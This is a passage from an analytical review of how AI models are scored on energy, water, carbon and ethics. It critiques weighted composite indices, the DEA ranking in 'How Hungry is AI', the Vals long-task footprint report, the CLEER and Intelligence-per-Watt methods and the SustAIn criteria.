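Bahi and colleagues are more careful about the weights. They describe the defaults as their own proposal and recommend publishing the score under two sets of weights, the defaults and one that reflects local priorities, next to the unweighted figures. They suggest that in a region short of water, an assessor might raise water to 0.32, lower energy and carbon to 0.30 each and keep electronic waste at 0.08. If the two sets produce different rankings, the result depends on the choice of weights, and the assessor should justify that choice.

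The invented models show why this is good advice. Readers given only the 50/50 score would see B as the plain winner, but a second column at 80/20 would show them that A was also defensible. A second set of weights doesn't reveal double counting, though. In the comparison of the two services, with each group's weight split equally among its indicators, the first service still wins by 0.36 to 0.34 under the water-short region's weights, and the assessor would wrongly conclude that the result was safe.

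### For and against one number

A single score is useful in practice because people have to choose a model. Hugging Face listed 2.1 million models when Mehditabar and colleagues searched it, too many to compare on each measure separately, and the Pareto front would still leave a buyer with several to choose from. A purchasing department that sets its weights before seeing any offers also judges every supplier by the same rule, and has to state openly how much accuracy it would give up to save energy. Without a formula, it would still make that trade-off, but less consistently.

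Composite indices have remained in use in economics for similar reasons. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) quotes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which expected in 2003 that such indices would keep appearing because they are useful, "despite their many deficiencies".

The objection to a single score is that it hides the judgements behind it. Someone who sees a SAFIA score of 0.62 can't tell that it weights carbon four and a half times as heavily as electronic waste. NIST, the American standards agency, tells users of its product-comparison tool that ISO 14044, a standard for life-cycle assessment, forbids weighting in studies that support public claims that one product is better than a competitor's. *Weighting*, a guide from the consultancy PRé Sustainability, explains that consumers can't be expected to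 know what a weighted score implies. It adds that analysts may choose weights, knowingly or not, that give the result they want, and it recommends weighting mainly for decisions inside an organisation.

ISO allows weighting in some cases, and a separate specification (ISO, 2022) explains how to do it, partly for procurement teams and labelling schemes. The restriction applies only to life-cycle assessments, so it doesn't bind AI-CARE, which measures only electricity. But the reason for the restriction also applies to a public leaderboard of AI models. Bahi and colleagues want developers to adopt SAFIA or something like it for new releases, which would invite the kind of public comparison that the standard rules out.

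The objection is much weaker when the people who set the weights will also use the model. A hospital can give accuracy a weight of 80%, choose A, and take responsibility for the decision, but a leaderboard's publisher sets weights for people it doesn't know. Some methods try to avoid this by calculating the weights from the data. When there are only two qualities, it is simpler to publish the range of weights over which each model wins. A wins when accuracy's weight is above 72%, B wins from 19% to 72%, and C wins below 19%.

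## How Hungry is AI and scoring without fixed weights

Somebody has to choose the weights in a weighted sum such as AI-CARE's. Data envelopment analysis (DEA), which economists have used to compare banks and police departments, calculates them from the measurements instead. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) uses DEA to rank commercial language models by their ability relative to the energy and water each answer uses and the carbon it emits. The May 2025 version covers 30 models.

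They first had to estimate the energy, which providers rarely publish for individual models. But anyone can time the answers.

### Estimating energy from response times

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, records how long each one takes to produce its first token and how many tokens per second follow. Jegham and colleagues took these timings for three sizes of request, from 100 tokens in and 300 out to 10,000 in and 1,500 out, and put them into a formula:

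energy = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + wait for the first token) × power per request × PUE

The timings are measured, but the power per request is mostly estimated from assumptions. For most models, Jegham and colleagues assume an Nvidia server with eight H100 or closely related chips, which can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts. They estimate how much of that power a model uses and divide it by eight, the number of requests they assume the server handles at once.

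For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, How Hungry is AI assumes that all eight chips run at 45% to 60% of maximum power and the rest of the server at half. The chips account for about 5.6 of the server's maximum 10.2 kilowatts, so under these assumptions it draws about 5.2 kilowatts. One request's share is 650 watts, or 730 with a PUE of 1.12. A 300-token answer that takes two seconds would use 0.41 Wh, and the published figure for a short GPT-4o answer is 0.42 Wh.

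The number of chips a model occupies depends on its size, so Jegham and colleagues sorted the models into five classes by number of parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, keep those numbers private, so the team guessed their models' classes from speed and ability. They put the flagship models in the largest class, OpenAI's "mini" models in the next one down and GPT-4.1 nano in the middle class. Moving a model from the largest class to the next one down cuts its power per request by almost half, so one wrong guess can nearly halve or double the result.

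*How Hungry is AI* also uses speed to guess which type of chip a model runs on. GPT-4o mini ran 60% slower than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service and 27% slower on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A smaller model should be faster on the same chips, so the paper concludes that OpenAI was running GPT-4o mini on the older A100. Statistical tests confirmed that the energy estimates for the two services differ on longer answers. The tests don't establish the cause, because OpenAI could also have slowed the model down by packing more requests onto each server. On the longest requests, GPT-4o mini is estimated to use 18% more energy than the larger GPT-4o, because the formula assigns it about half the power for more than twice as long.

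### The assumed batch of eight

Jegham and colleagues chose a batch size of 8 as the midpoint between 4 and 16. They reason that providers keep batches small so that users don't wait, and they cite earlier studies in which batches of that size produced a first token in under a second, as most commercial services do.

How Hungry is AI calculates that going from a batch of 4 to 8 cuts the energy per answer by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cuts it by another 43%. GPT-4o's estimate of 0.42 Wh, which assumes a batch of 8, would be about 0.76 Wh with a batch of 4 and 0.24 Wh with a batch of 16. The published margin of ±0.13 Wh reflects only the variation in response times.

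A larger batch also slows each answer down, which can raise the formula's energy estimate even as the true energy per answer falls. Suppose a provider goes from 8 to 16 requests at once and each answer takes 30% longer. The formula would still use a batch size of 8, so its energy estimate would rise by 30%. Based on the paper's own power figures, the true energy per answer would fall by about a quarter.

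Something like this may have happened with three of Meta's Llama models, which all have 70 billion parameters and which the paper places on Amazon's cloud. For a short answer, it gives 0.64 Wh for Llama 3, 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 and 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3. The models fall in the same size class, so the whole 4.5-fold range comes from response times. Differences in how the hosts ran the models seem a likelier explanation than differences in how much energy the models need.

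### Results for the models of 2025

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The table gives the estimates in watt-hours for some of them:

| Model | 300 tokens out | 1,000 tokens out | 1,500 tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 | 2.78 | 5.52 |
| o4-mini (high) | 2.92 | 5.04 | 5.67 |
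| o3 | 7.03 | 21.41 | 39.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.82 | 29.00 | 33.63 |

The last three are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 uses nearly as much energy for a short answer as for a long one, probably because it spends most of the time reasoning before it starts to answer. At the power the formula assigns to it, 23.82 Wh is more than a minute and a half of computing.

To get water and carbon, Jegham and colleagues multiply the energy by figures for each provider's data centres and electricity:

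| Host | PUE | Water on site (litres per kWh) | Water at power stations (litres per kWh) | Carbon (g CO2e per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure (OpenAI) | 1.12 | 0.30 | 3.14 | 353 |
| Amazon (Anthropic, Meta) | 1.14 | 0.18 | 3.14 | 385 |
| DeepSeek | 1.27 | 1.20 | 6.02 | 600 |

A short GPT-4o answer consumes about 1.4 millilitres of water, more than 90% of it at power stations, and emits 0.15 grams of CO2e. The water figure is about five times Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres, which excludes water consumed at power stations.

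Jegham and colleagues exclude idle chips from the count because they can't tell what providers do with them. They also exclude embodied emissions, arguing that nobody can attribute manufacturing to a particular service and that assigning the hardware's whole footprint to current use would inflate the result. Google's life-cycle study avoided that inflation by spreading the emissions over each machine's working life. Leaving out embodied emissions lowers every figure but probably has little effect on the order of the models.

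*How Hungry is AI* also estimates GPT-4o's total electricity use for 2025. It starts from 700 million queries a day and assumes that use grows 20% a month until May and more slowly after that, and that four fifths of the answers are short and the rest medium. The result is 0.39 to 0.46 terawatt-hours, slightly more than what 35,000 American homes use in a year and about a thousandth of what all data centres used in 2025.

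### Microsoft's estimate for a busy server

Researchers at Microsoft took the opposite approach. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which first appeared that September, start with the throughput of a whole server at full load, so they don't need to guess a batch size:

energy = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens per second for the whole server

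Suppose a server with eight H100s draws 7.1 kilowatts, produces 2,000 tokens per second and runs in a data center with a PUE of 1.2. It takes 0.15 seconds to produce a 300-token answer and uses about 0.36 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues ran this calculation 10,000 times with varying answer lengths, power draws and PUEs, using benchmark speeds for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median was 0.31 Wh, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When the typical answer grew from 300 tokens to 5,000, as with reasoning models, the median rose to 3.91 Wh.

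They conclude that widely cited energy estimates from tests without the batching and fast software of a real service are 4 to 20 times too high. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AI Energy Score gives 1.01 Wh even after an adjustment for 8-bit numbers, while their own estimate is 0.09 Wh. For Mixtral 8x22B, an IEA estimate is 1.25 Wh, while theirs is 0.06 Wh.

The charge doesn't apply to the 0.42 Wh figure for GPT-4o, which Oviedo and colleagues list as consistent with their range. Other evidence supports that figure. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates about 0.3 Wh, based on the amount of computation an answer needs rather than its speed. Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, published a month after the first version of the study, is also close. In a slide presentation, Jegham and colleagues say their method gives 1.09 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer from Mistral Large 2, compared with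 the 1.14 grams Mistral reported. This is a weaker check because that model was not among the original 30 and Mistral's figure includes hardware manufacturing.

But the Microsoft comparison stops at GPT-4o, and both teams also estimated two Llama models. ML.ENERGY has measured the same two, counting only the chips. The table gives watt-hours for an answer of roughly 300 tokens:

| Model | Jegham and colleagues | Oviedo and colleagues, median and middle half | ML.ENERGY, chips only |
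|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.99 | 0.39 (0.19–0.68) | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 | 0.09 (0.05–0.17) | 0.04 |

The estimates from response times are 5 and 12 times as high as Microsoft's, while the measurements are much closer to Microsoft's, even allowing for the rest of the server. The assumed batch size probably explains most of the gap. An estimate of 1.99 Wh implies that the whole server produces about 250 tokens per second. Two benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected for Llama 3.1 405B, with 500 tokens in and 2,000 out, recorded 2,050 and 3,662 tokens per second. Amazon may run a little-used model with few requests at a time, so the higher energy estimate could be right for that service, but it would still be a poor guide to the model's energy use in general.

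Microsoft's figure, by contrast, is probably too low. All of its authors work for Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and benefits from a low number. Most of the speeds come from Nvidia's documentation for its own software, and a fully loaded server may reply more slowly than a chat service can allow. The 0.31 Wh figure also leaves out spare machines, periods of low demand and the network between servers. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for these when they calculate totals, which would bring the median to about 0.41 Wh.

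In August 2025 the Rhode Island team applied its method to GPT-5 and estimated an average of 18.35 Wh per query, compared with 2.12 Wh for GPT-4, Chang reported in the technology newspaper DigiTimes. If OpenAI handled 16 requests at once instead of 8, the GPT-5 figure would fall to about 10 Wh, based on the team's own estimate of the effect. GPT-5 probably does use much more energy than its predecessors when it reasons at length, but the reported 8.6-fold increase depends on assumptions that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

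### Each model under its most favourable weights

DEA compares what each system produces with what it consumes. It divides a system's output by a weighted sum of its inputs, then divides that ratio by the highest ratio any system gets with the same weights. DEA chooses the weights separately for each system to give it the highest possible score, so unfavorable weights can't explain a low score.

For the three invented models, accuracy is the output, and energy and price are the inputs. If only price counts, B delivers 80 accuracy points for each cent, C delivers 30 and A delivers 22.5. Dividing each figure by B's 80 gives scores of 1 for B, 0.38 for C and 0.28 for A. If only energy counts, C scores 1, B 0.33 and A 0.08. B and C can therefore both reach 1, but A can't score above 0.28, because no mixture of the two weights gives it a higher score than price alone.

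B and C tie. Ties are common because, with enough inputs, most systems look excellent under some set of weights. Jegham and colleagues therefore used cross-efficiency, which averages each system's scores under its own best weights and every other system's best weights. They say this reduces the bias of scoring each system only under the weights that favor it most.

| Model | Under A's weights (price) | Under B's weights (price) | Under C's weights (energy) | Average |
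|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

B wins only because the second column puts all the weight on price, which is one of many sets of weights that give B a score of 1. B also scores 1 if a watt-hour counts as much as 1.25 cents, and C scores 1 under those weights too. If the software returned those weights for B instead, C's average would rise to 0.79 and C would beat B, with no change to either model.

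This weakness of cross-efficiency is well known. Analysts usually add a rule for choosing among the tied weights, such as picking those that give rivals the highest scores, or the lowest. Jegham and colleagues mention no such rule in describing their method.

The average also depends on which models are compared, as the AI-CARE score does. If C's developer released an identical model under another name, two of the four sets of weights would favor energy, and C would overtake B by 0.69 to 0.67. OpenAI made 14 of the 30 models in the study.

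This form of DEA also assumes that output should grow in proportion to inputs, so C can score well despite its low accuracy if its inputs are small enough. A standard variant drops that assumption and would give A a score of 1, because no combination of B and C reaches 90% accuracy. All three models would then score 1, and the scores would not help a buyer choose between them.

### The ranking and what drives it

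In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with a cross-efficiency of 0.886, followed by o4-mini (high) with 0.867 and o3-mini with 0.840. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.060 and DeepSeek-R1 came last with 0.058.

The output in this calculation is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combination of tests in which knowledge and reasoning count for half, mathematics for a quarter and coding for a quarter. So the method still contains fixed weights, which Artificial Analysis chose and a buyer who cares only about coding can't change.

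The five inputs are energy per answer, PUE, water on site, water at power stations and carbon intensity. PUE counts twice, because the energy figure already includes it. The larger problem is that the last four inputs describe the data centre and are the same for every model in it, so a model that uses a lot of energy can look efficient. If we add PUE as a third input for the three invented models and put them in the same building, A can score 1 with all the weight on PUE, because it has the highest accuracy and the same PUE as the others. Its best score rises from 0.28 to 1, and its average from 0.21 to about 0.45.

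In the published ranking, o4-mini (high) finished above GPT-4.1 nano, although its estimated energy use is 12 to 28 times as high, depending on the length of the request. Scoring on energy alone could not have produced this order, because no two models differ that much in ability on the index, so the data-centre inputs must have received much of the weight.

If millilitres of water and grams of carbon per answer replaced the four inputs, the score would measure the resource use that the paper's title refers to. But, like SAFIA's indicators, these measures would add nothing to a comparison between models that share a data centre.

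Amazon and Microsoft publish some figures for their own data centres, but for DeepSeek, How Hungry is AI uses Chinese national averages throughout, and DeepSeek's scores depend on them. Jegham and colleagues then suggest that DeepSeek's high water use and emissions reflect inefficient data centres. That reasoning is circular, because they assumed the inefficiency when they used those averages. DeepSeek's real data centres could be better or worse than average.

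A later revision of the paper, which adds a case study of GPT-5, lets us see how much the host matters. It scores the DeepSeek models on Microsoft's Azure as well as on DeepSeek's own service:

| Model | On DeepSeek's service | On Azure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.059 | 0.523 |

The same models score eight or nine times as high in another company's data centre, partly because the multipliers differ and presumably also because Azure answers faster. The score therefore rates a model and its host together, just as Google's goodput per CO2e rated a chip and its site.

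The revision also changed the top of the ranking. It puts o3-mini first with 0.884 and o1-mini second with 0.836, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops to third with 0.825. These gaps are too small to show which model is best, because the assumed batch size alone can change an energy estimate by a factor of three. Researchers still cite the study, for example in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026).

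Jegham and colleagues propose that governments limit a model's energy use, water use and carbon emissions per answer, and they offer their method for checking compliance. To apply it fairly, a regulator would need each provider's real batch sizes, chips and data-centre figures. A provider willing to share these could also share its meter readings, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

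## The Vals report on accuracy, price and footprint of long tasks

The longest answer that Jegham and colleagues modelled had 1,500 tokens. AI agents now do jobs that take many steps and far more text, such as migrating old software or analysing a company's accounts. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, scores them on the Vals Index, a set of 2,157 long tasks in finance, coding, health, law and other fields. In *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) estimated the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of 16 models on these tasks, and asked whether a model's price reveals its footprint.

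### Footprints from output tokens

Vals estimated electricity use instead of metering servers. It counted the tokens each model wrote and passed the counts to EcoLogits, an open-source library (Rincé and Banse, 2025). EcoLogits assumes a type of server and estimates the electricity from the number of output tokens and the size of the model. It needs the total number of parameters, which determines how many chips it takes to hold the model, and the number of active parameters (the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token), which determines how much calculation each token takes. OpenGateLLM, French government software that uses EcoLogits to report the footprint of each request, assumes that all parameters are active if nobody enters the number of active ones. That would greatly overstate the energy use of a mixture-of-experts model.

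Developers of closed models keep these sizes private, so Vals could cover only open-weight models. This leaves out the best performers. On 6 October 2026 the top three models in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, all closed, were Gemini 4 Argon with 68.9%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 63.1%.

The estimates also exclude the energy used to read inputs, which matters a lot for agents because they send their growing history to the model at every step. In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, the software developer Wickham (2026) published six months of his coding logs, which total about 5,900 million tokens read from a cache, 113 million fresh input tokens and 34 million output tokens. Cached tokens take little energy because the server has kept the results of processing them, but it must process fresh tokens in full. With Kimi K3, a model from the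 Chinese company Moonshot, Wickham used 75 million fresh input tokens and 7 million output tokens. If reading a fresh token took a tenth as much energy as writing one, an illustrative guess, counting only output tokens would miss more than half of the energy.

### Twelve times the energy for four more points

Kimi K3 had the highest accuracy of the open-weight models, at 57%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came second, four points behind. The table shows some of the energy estimates. The last column is the energy for the full run divided by 2,157 tasks.

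| Model | Full run | Per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 24 kWh | 11 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 140 kWh | 65 Wh |
| Kimi K2.6 | 222 kWh | 103 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 460 kWh | 213 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 869 kWh | 403 Wh |
| Kimi K3 | 1,700 kWh | 788 Wh |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,800 kWh | 834 Wh |

K3 used about 12 times as much energy as V4 Flash. If the scores are roughly the share of tasks completed, K3 finished about 86 more tasks for an extra 1,560 kWh, or 18 kWh for each additional success. That is about $2.20 of electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 7 kilograms of CO2e on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. A law firm would readily pay $2.20 for a finished task that saves an hour of a lawyer's time. It is harder to judge whether the emissions are worthwhile, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to decide that.

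V4 Flash came second to K3 on accuracy, so any other model that used more energy than V4 Flash was worse on both measures. Seven of the sixteen models are therefore not on the Pareto front for accuracy and energy, including Qwen3.8 Max and both versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A buyer could still prefer one of them for a particular field, because the index averages over several.

Fowler and colleagues compare the gap between K3 and V4 Flash to charging a laptop twenty times instead of once, and a full K3 run to a month of an average American home's electricity. In their table, the gap is 12 times and the run uses two months of electricity. The prose and the table probably come from different versions of the calculation. The figures will soon be out of date. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled a 3-trillion-parameter successor,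 Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October.

### Testing the claim about price

Fowler and colleagues argue that price is an imperfect proxy for footprint. Their example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they describe as nearly 15 times cheaper than Kimi K3 per output token and about 6 times cheaper per task, with roughly the same footprint. Their own table doesn't support the last part:

| | Kimi K3 relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro |
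|---|---|
| Price per output token | nearly 15 times as high |
| Cost per task | about 6 times as high |
| Energy, first version of V4 Pro | 3.7 times as high |
| Energy, 0813 version of V4 Pro | 2.0 times as high |

The claim may rest on the same older figures as the comparison with a home. That home uses 865 kWh of electricity a month, almost exactly what the 0813 version used, so if K3's estimate was once that low, the two models did have the same footprint in those figures.

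The cheaper model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, did use less energy than K3, but the difference in price per token overstated the energy gap by a factor of four to eight. Cost per task was a better guide because it reflects how many tokens a model needs, but each dollar spent on V4 Pro still corresponded to 1.6 to 3 times as much energy as a dollar spent on K3. A company that estimated its footprint from its AI bill would therefore underestimate it after switching from K3 to V4 Pro.

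Comparing the two versions of V4 Pro is more instructive than comparing either with K3. The later version used 1.9 times as much energy. If they are the same size, as the shared name suggests, nearly all of that increase must come from longer output, which a price per token can't reflect.

Of the three invented models, a buyer who used price as a stand-in for energy would pick B, at 1 cent per task, although C uses a quarter as much electricity. In the other two pairs, the cheaper model also uses less electricity, so price gives the wrong order in one pair out of three, compared with about one in five in the Sustainable AI Group's estimates.

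### Why price and energy part ways

Electricity is a small part of what customers pay. Wickham estimated K3's energy use from the rated power of a server with eight Nvidia GB300 chips, which draws about 12.7 kilowatts including processors, network and storage. Data-center overhead (a PUE of 1.25) and some idle time raise that to 17.5 kilowatts. At 93 billion tokens a month, this comes to 0.14 kWh per million tokens, counting cached input, fresh input and output. He paid an average of 69 cents per million tokens, so each dollar bought about 0.2 kWh. At 12 cents per kWh, that electricity costs 2.4 cents. The rest covers other costs and profit, and a provider can change its profit margin without using more or less electricity. Fowler and colleagues add that some providers sell tokens at steep discounts to win customers.

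Wickham nevertheless assumed that energy rises with price, because he had no better way to estimate the energy use of the closed models that made up most of his spending. He concedes that the assumption is probably not very reasonable. For example, he spent $2,510 on about 1,450 million Claude Fable 5 tokens, which would have taken 500 kWh if energy follows price, but 200 kWh if a Fable token takes as much energy as a K3 token. The actual figure could be outside that range.

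The price also depends on the time of day. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours as off-peak. Off-peak, a million tokens cost 0.3 cents for cached input, 15 cents for fresh input and 60 cents for output. An agent that reads a million tokens, 90% of them cached, and writes 10,000 would cost 2.4 cents off-peak and 4.7 cents at peak. It probably uses no more energy at peak, and may well use less, because busy servers process larger batches. Output accounts for only a quarter of the agent's cost, which is another reason why the listed output price is a poor guide to what an agent costs.

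Prices also don't reflect the carbon emissions of the local grid. *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), by the Swedish provider Berget AI, calculates that a typical Kimi K3 request on identical hardware emits 0.4 grams of CO2 in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. Berget AI benefits from the comparison because it sells computing in Sweden, but it used location-based figures, so energy certificates didn't produce the difference.

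### Cost per task

Cost per task tracks energy use better than token prices do, so buyers can use a benchmark that reports it as a rough check on both cost and energy. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports cost per task for AA-Briefcase, a private test in which agents search thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and design mock-ups. Scores are Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess.

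| Model | Elo on AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1501 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1388 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1347 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 816 |

K3 took nearly an hour per task in the test and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Yet Wickham paid less per token for K3, 69 cents per million compared with about 91 cents for Opus 4.8. His work used a different mix of tokens from the test, but K3 most likely cost more in the test because it processes many more tokens to finish a job.

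Artificial Analysis also reports that K3 costs roughly ten times as much per task, presumably compared with Kimi K2.6. In the Vals table, K3 used 7.7 times as much energy as K2.6. The similarity may be partly luck, since the tests differ and one ratio compares dollars while the other compares estimated watt-hours. But we would expect similar ratios when one developer sells two generations of a model on similar terms, because its margins then distort the comparison less.

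Dividing these Elo ratings by dollars to get "intelligence per dollar" would be meaningless because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change the ranking of the ratios without changing any result. Pass rates are better suited to this calculation. K3 met 51% of the test's requirements, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Closed models and CLEER

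CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), the Sustainable AI Group's method for closed models, starts from measurements rather than parameter counts. The group tested open models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and measured the energy used for more than 425 million tokens.

To turn energy per token into energy per session, they took token counts from public records of chatbot conversations and coding sessions. For the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. Dellinger (2026) reports in *When It Comes to Energy Use, AI Agents Could Make Chatbots Look* that researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology found a similar upper end, with agents using up to 136.5 times as much energy per query as ordinary chatbots. The agents averaged 348 Wh per query for a model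 of commercial size. If both numbers describe the same model, the ordinary query took about 2.6 Wh, more than seven times the figure Altman gave for ChatGPT. Such multiples depend as much on the chat chosen for comparison as on the agent.

CLEER's wide boundary includes the chips, the host server, idle capacity, cooling, and the emissions from making the hardware and constructing the building. The Sustainable AI Group's default electricity assumptions are pessimistic, with a gas-fired power station on site emitting 640 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.45. Wickham's sources give an American grid average of 348 grams and PUEs of 1.09 to 1.17 for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The defaults more than double the operational emissions of a model in an efficient building on an average grid. Users can change both settings, and the defaults do not affect the ranking of models, but a company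 that used the default figures in its carbon accounts could seriously overstate its emissions.

The Sustainable AI Group also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This is compatible with the IEA's finding that energy per AI task has fallen tenfold a year. A task of fixed difficulty takes less energy as small models become able to do it, while developers put the savings into more capable flagship models.

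CLEER's estimates are calibrated against the few figures that providers have disclosed, so their agreement with those figures is weak evidence that they are accurate. Its use of a fixed number of tokens is a bigger limitation for agents. For example, CLEER would probably give nearly the same result for the two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Vals's estimates for them differ almost twofold.

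Vals counts the tokens that each model uses on a task, including closed models, but assumes the hardware. CLEER assumes the token counts but measures the hardware, so multiplying Vals's counts by CLEER's energy per token would give an estimate of energy per task for Claude or GPT. The estimate would have the errors of both methods.

### Accuracy per watt on a laptop

*Intelligence per Watt*, by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI, examines how much of this work could be done outside data centres. They ran more than 20 small models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on eight kinds of chip, using a million chat and reasoning questions. Their main measure is accuracy per watt. Chat questions have no single right answer, so another language model compared each small model's answer with a much larger model's, and the small model's answer counted as correct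 if it was at least as good.

The table shows the best small model and the best local chip of each year. The last column gives the implied power draw, which is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
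| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, as accuracy tripled and power fell by a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule rose more, 18-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner.

The three invented models show how accuracy per watt can favour a model that uses more energy. Suppose they take the times in this table:

| Model | Time per task | Average power | Accuracy points per watt |
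|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 s | 300 W | 0.30 |
| B | 20 s | 360 W | 0.22 |
| C | 12 s | 150 W | 0.40 |

A beats B on accuracy per watt because it uses five times as much energy but takes six times as long. Accuracy per watt suits laptops and phones, which can shed only a limited amount of heat. The paper reports that its main conclusions hold for both measures.

Small models can correctly answer 88.7% of the questions, assuming someone always knows which of the 20 or more models will get a question right. The best single model answered 71.4% correctly, and accuracy was much lower in technical fields such as engineering.

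Local chips were less efficient than data-centre chips. When each handled one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per joule. A real cloud service does much better because it can process many requests together, which a laptop serving one person can't. The researchers found that processing 64 requests together raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold.

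The paper nonetheless finds large energy savings from combining local and cloud models. The researchers simulated a day with 80.2 million questions and compared sending them all to a large model in the cloud with sending the easy ones to small models on Apple machines. Perfect sorting cut energy use by 80.4%, and sorting that was right 80% of the time cut it by 64.3%. The second figure is 80% of the first because the simulation sends every wrongly sorted question to the large model. Real sorting would also send some hard questions to a small model, and users might not notice its wrong answers.

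The researchers attribute most of the saving to the smaller models rather than the local chips. A cloud provider could therefore probably save more by running the same small models in large batches, so the result supports using small models more than it supports running them on laptops.

The same approach could work for Vals's long tasks. If V4 Flash tried all 2,157 tasks and K3 ran only the 47% that V4 Flash failed, the run would use about 940 kWh instead of 1,700 and would complete at least as many tasks as K3 alone. The energy saving would be smaller if the failed tasks were the longest. Someone would have to detect each failure, which is easy when a program won't run but much harder when a forty-page financial analysis contains one wrong assumption.

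## SustAIn and the attempt to include ethics

If a bank used the most efficient model in the Vals table to refuse loans to an ethnic minority, the model would keep its place in every ranking described so far. It would also keep its place if the people who labelled its training data earned too little to live on. SustAIn, a German research project, tried to put harms like these on the same scorecard as energy and carbon. According to AlgorithmWatch's *About SustAIn*, the partners were AlgorithmWatch (a non-profit that investigates automated decisions), the Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) and the DAI Lab (an AI laboratory at TU Berlin). The German environment ministry funded the project, which ran from November 2020 to January 2024.

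AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn* defines an AI system as sustainable if its development and use respect planetary boundaries (the limits beyond which damage to the climate, water or wildlife threatens the Earth's stability), don't reinforce problematic economic dynamics, and don't endanger social cohesion. Doing well on one condition doesn't make up for failing another.

### Nineteen criteria

The team's first report, IÖW's *Nachhaltigkeitskriterien für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), proposed 13 criteria and some extra indicators for how an organisation manages its AI. *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) grouped the management indicators into six more criteria, for a total of 19 criteria and 67 indicators. The team drew on 112 academic publications and eight existing impact assessments, but devised many of the economic indicators itself because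 the literature offered few.

| Group | Criteria | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Defined responsibilities; code of conduct; stakeholder participation; documentation; risk management; complaint mechanism | 11 |
| Social | Openness about the system and who answers for it; fairness; reliability, with people in control; privacy and users' freedom to choose; design that involves and suits all kinds of users; respect for different cultures | 23 |
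| Environmental | Energy consumption; CO2 and greenhouse gas emissions; sustainability potential in application; embodied and shared resource consumption of hardware | 22 |
| Economic | Market diversity and room for innovation; whether small customers benefit as much as large ones; jobs, pay and conditions | 11 |

Rohde and colleagues link nearly every criterion to one or more phases in a system's life, from the organisation's first plans to the decisions people make with the finished model. The framework covers disposal only for hardware, with indicators for recycling, reuse and waste, and has no indicator for retiring the model itself. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it fits a loan-scoring model better than a chatbot.

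Only a few of the indicators are quantities, such as the carbon footprint or the hardware recycling rate, and most of the others record whether an organisation does something. This difference strongly affects what a high score means, as four of the indicators show.

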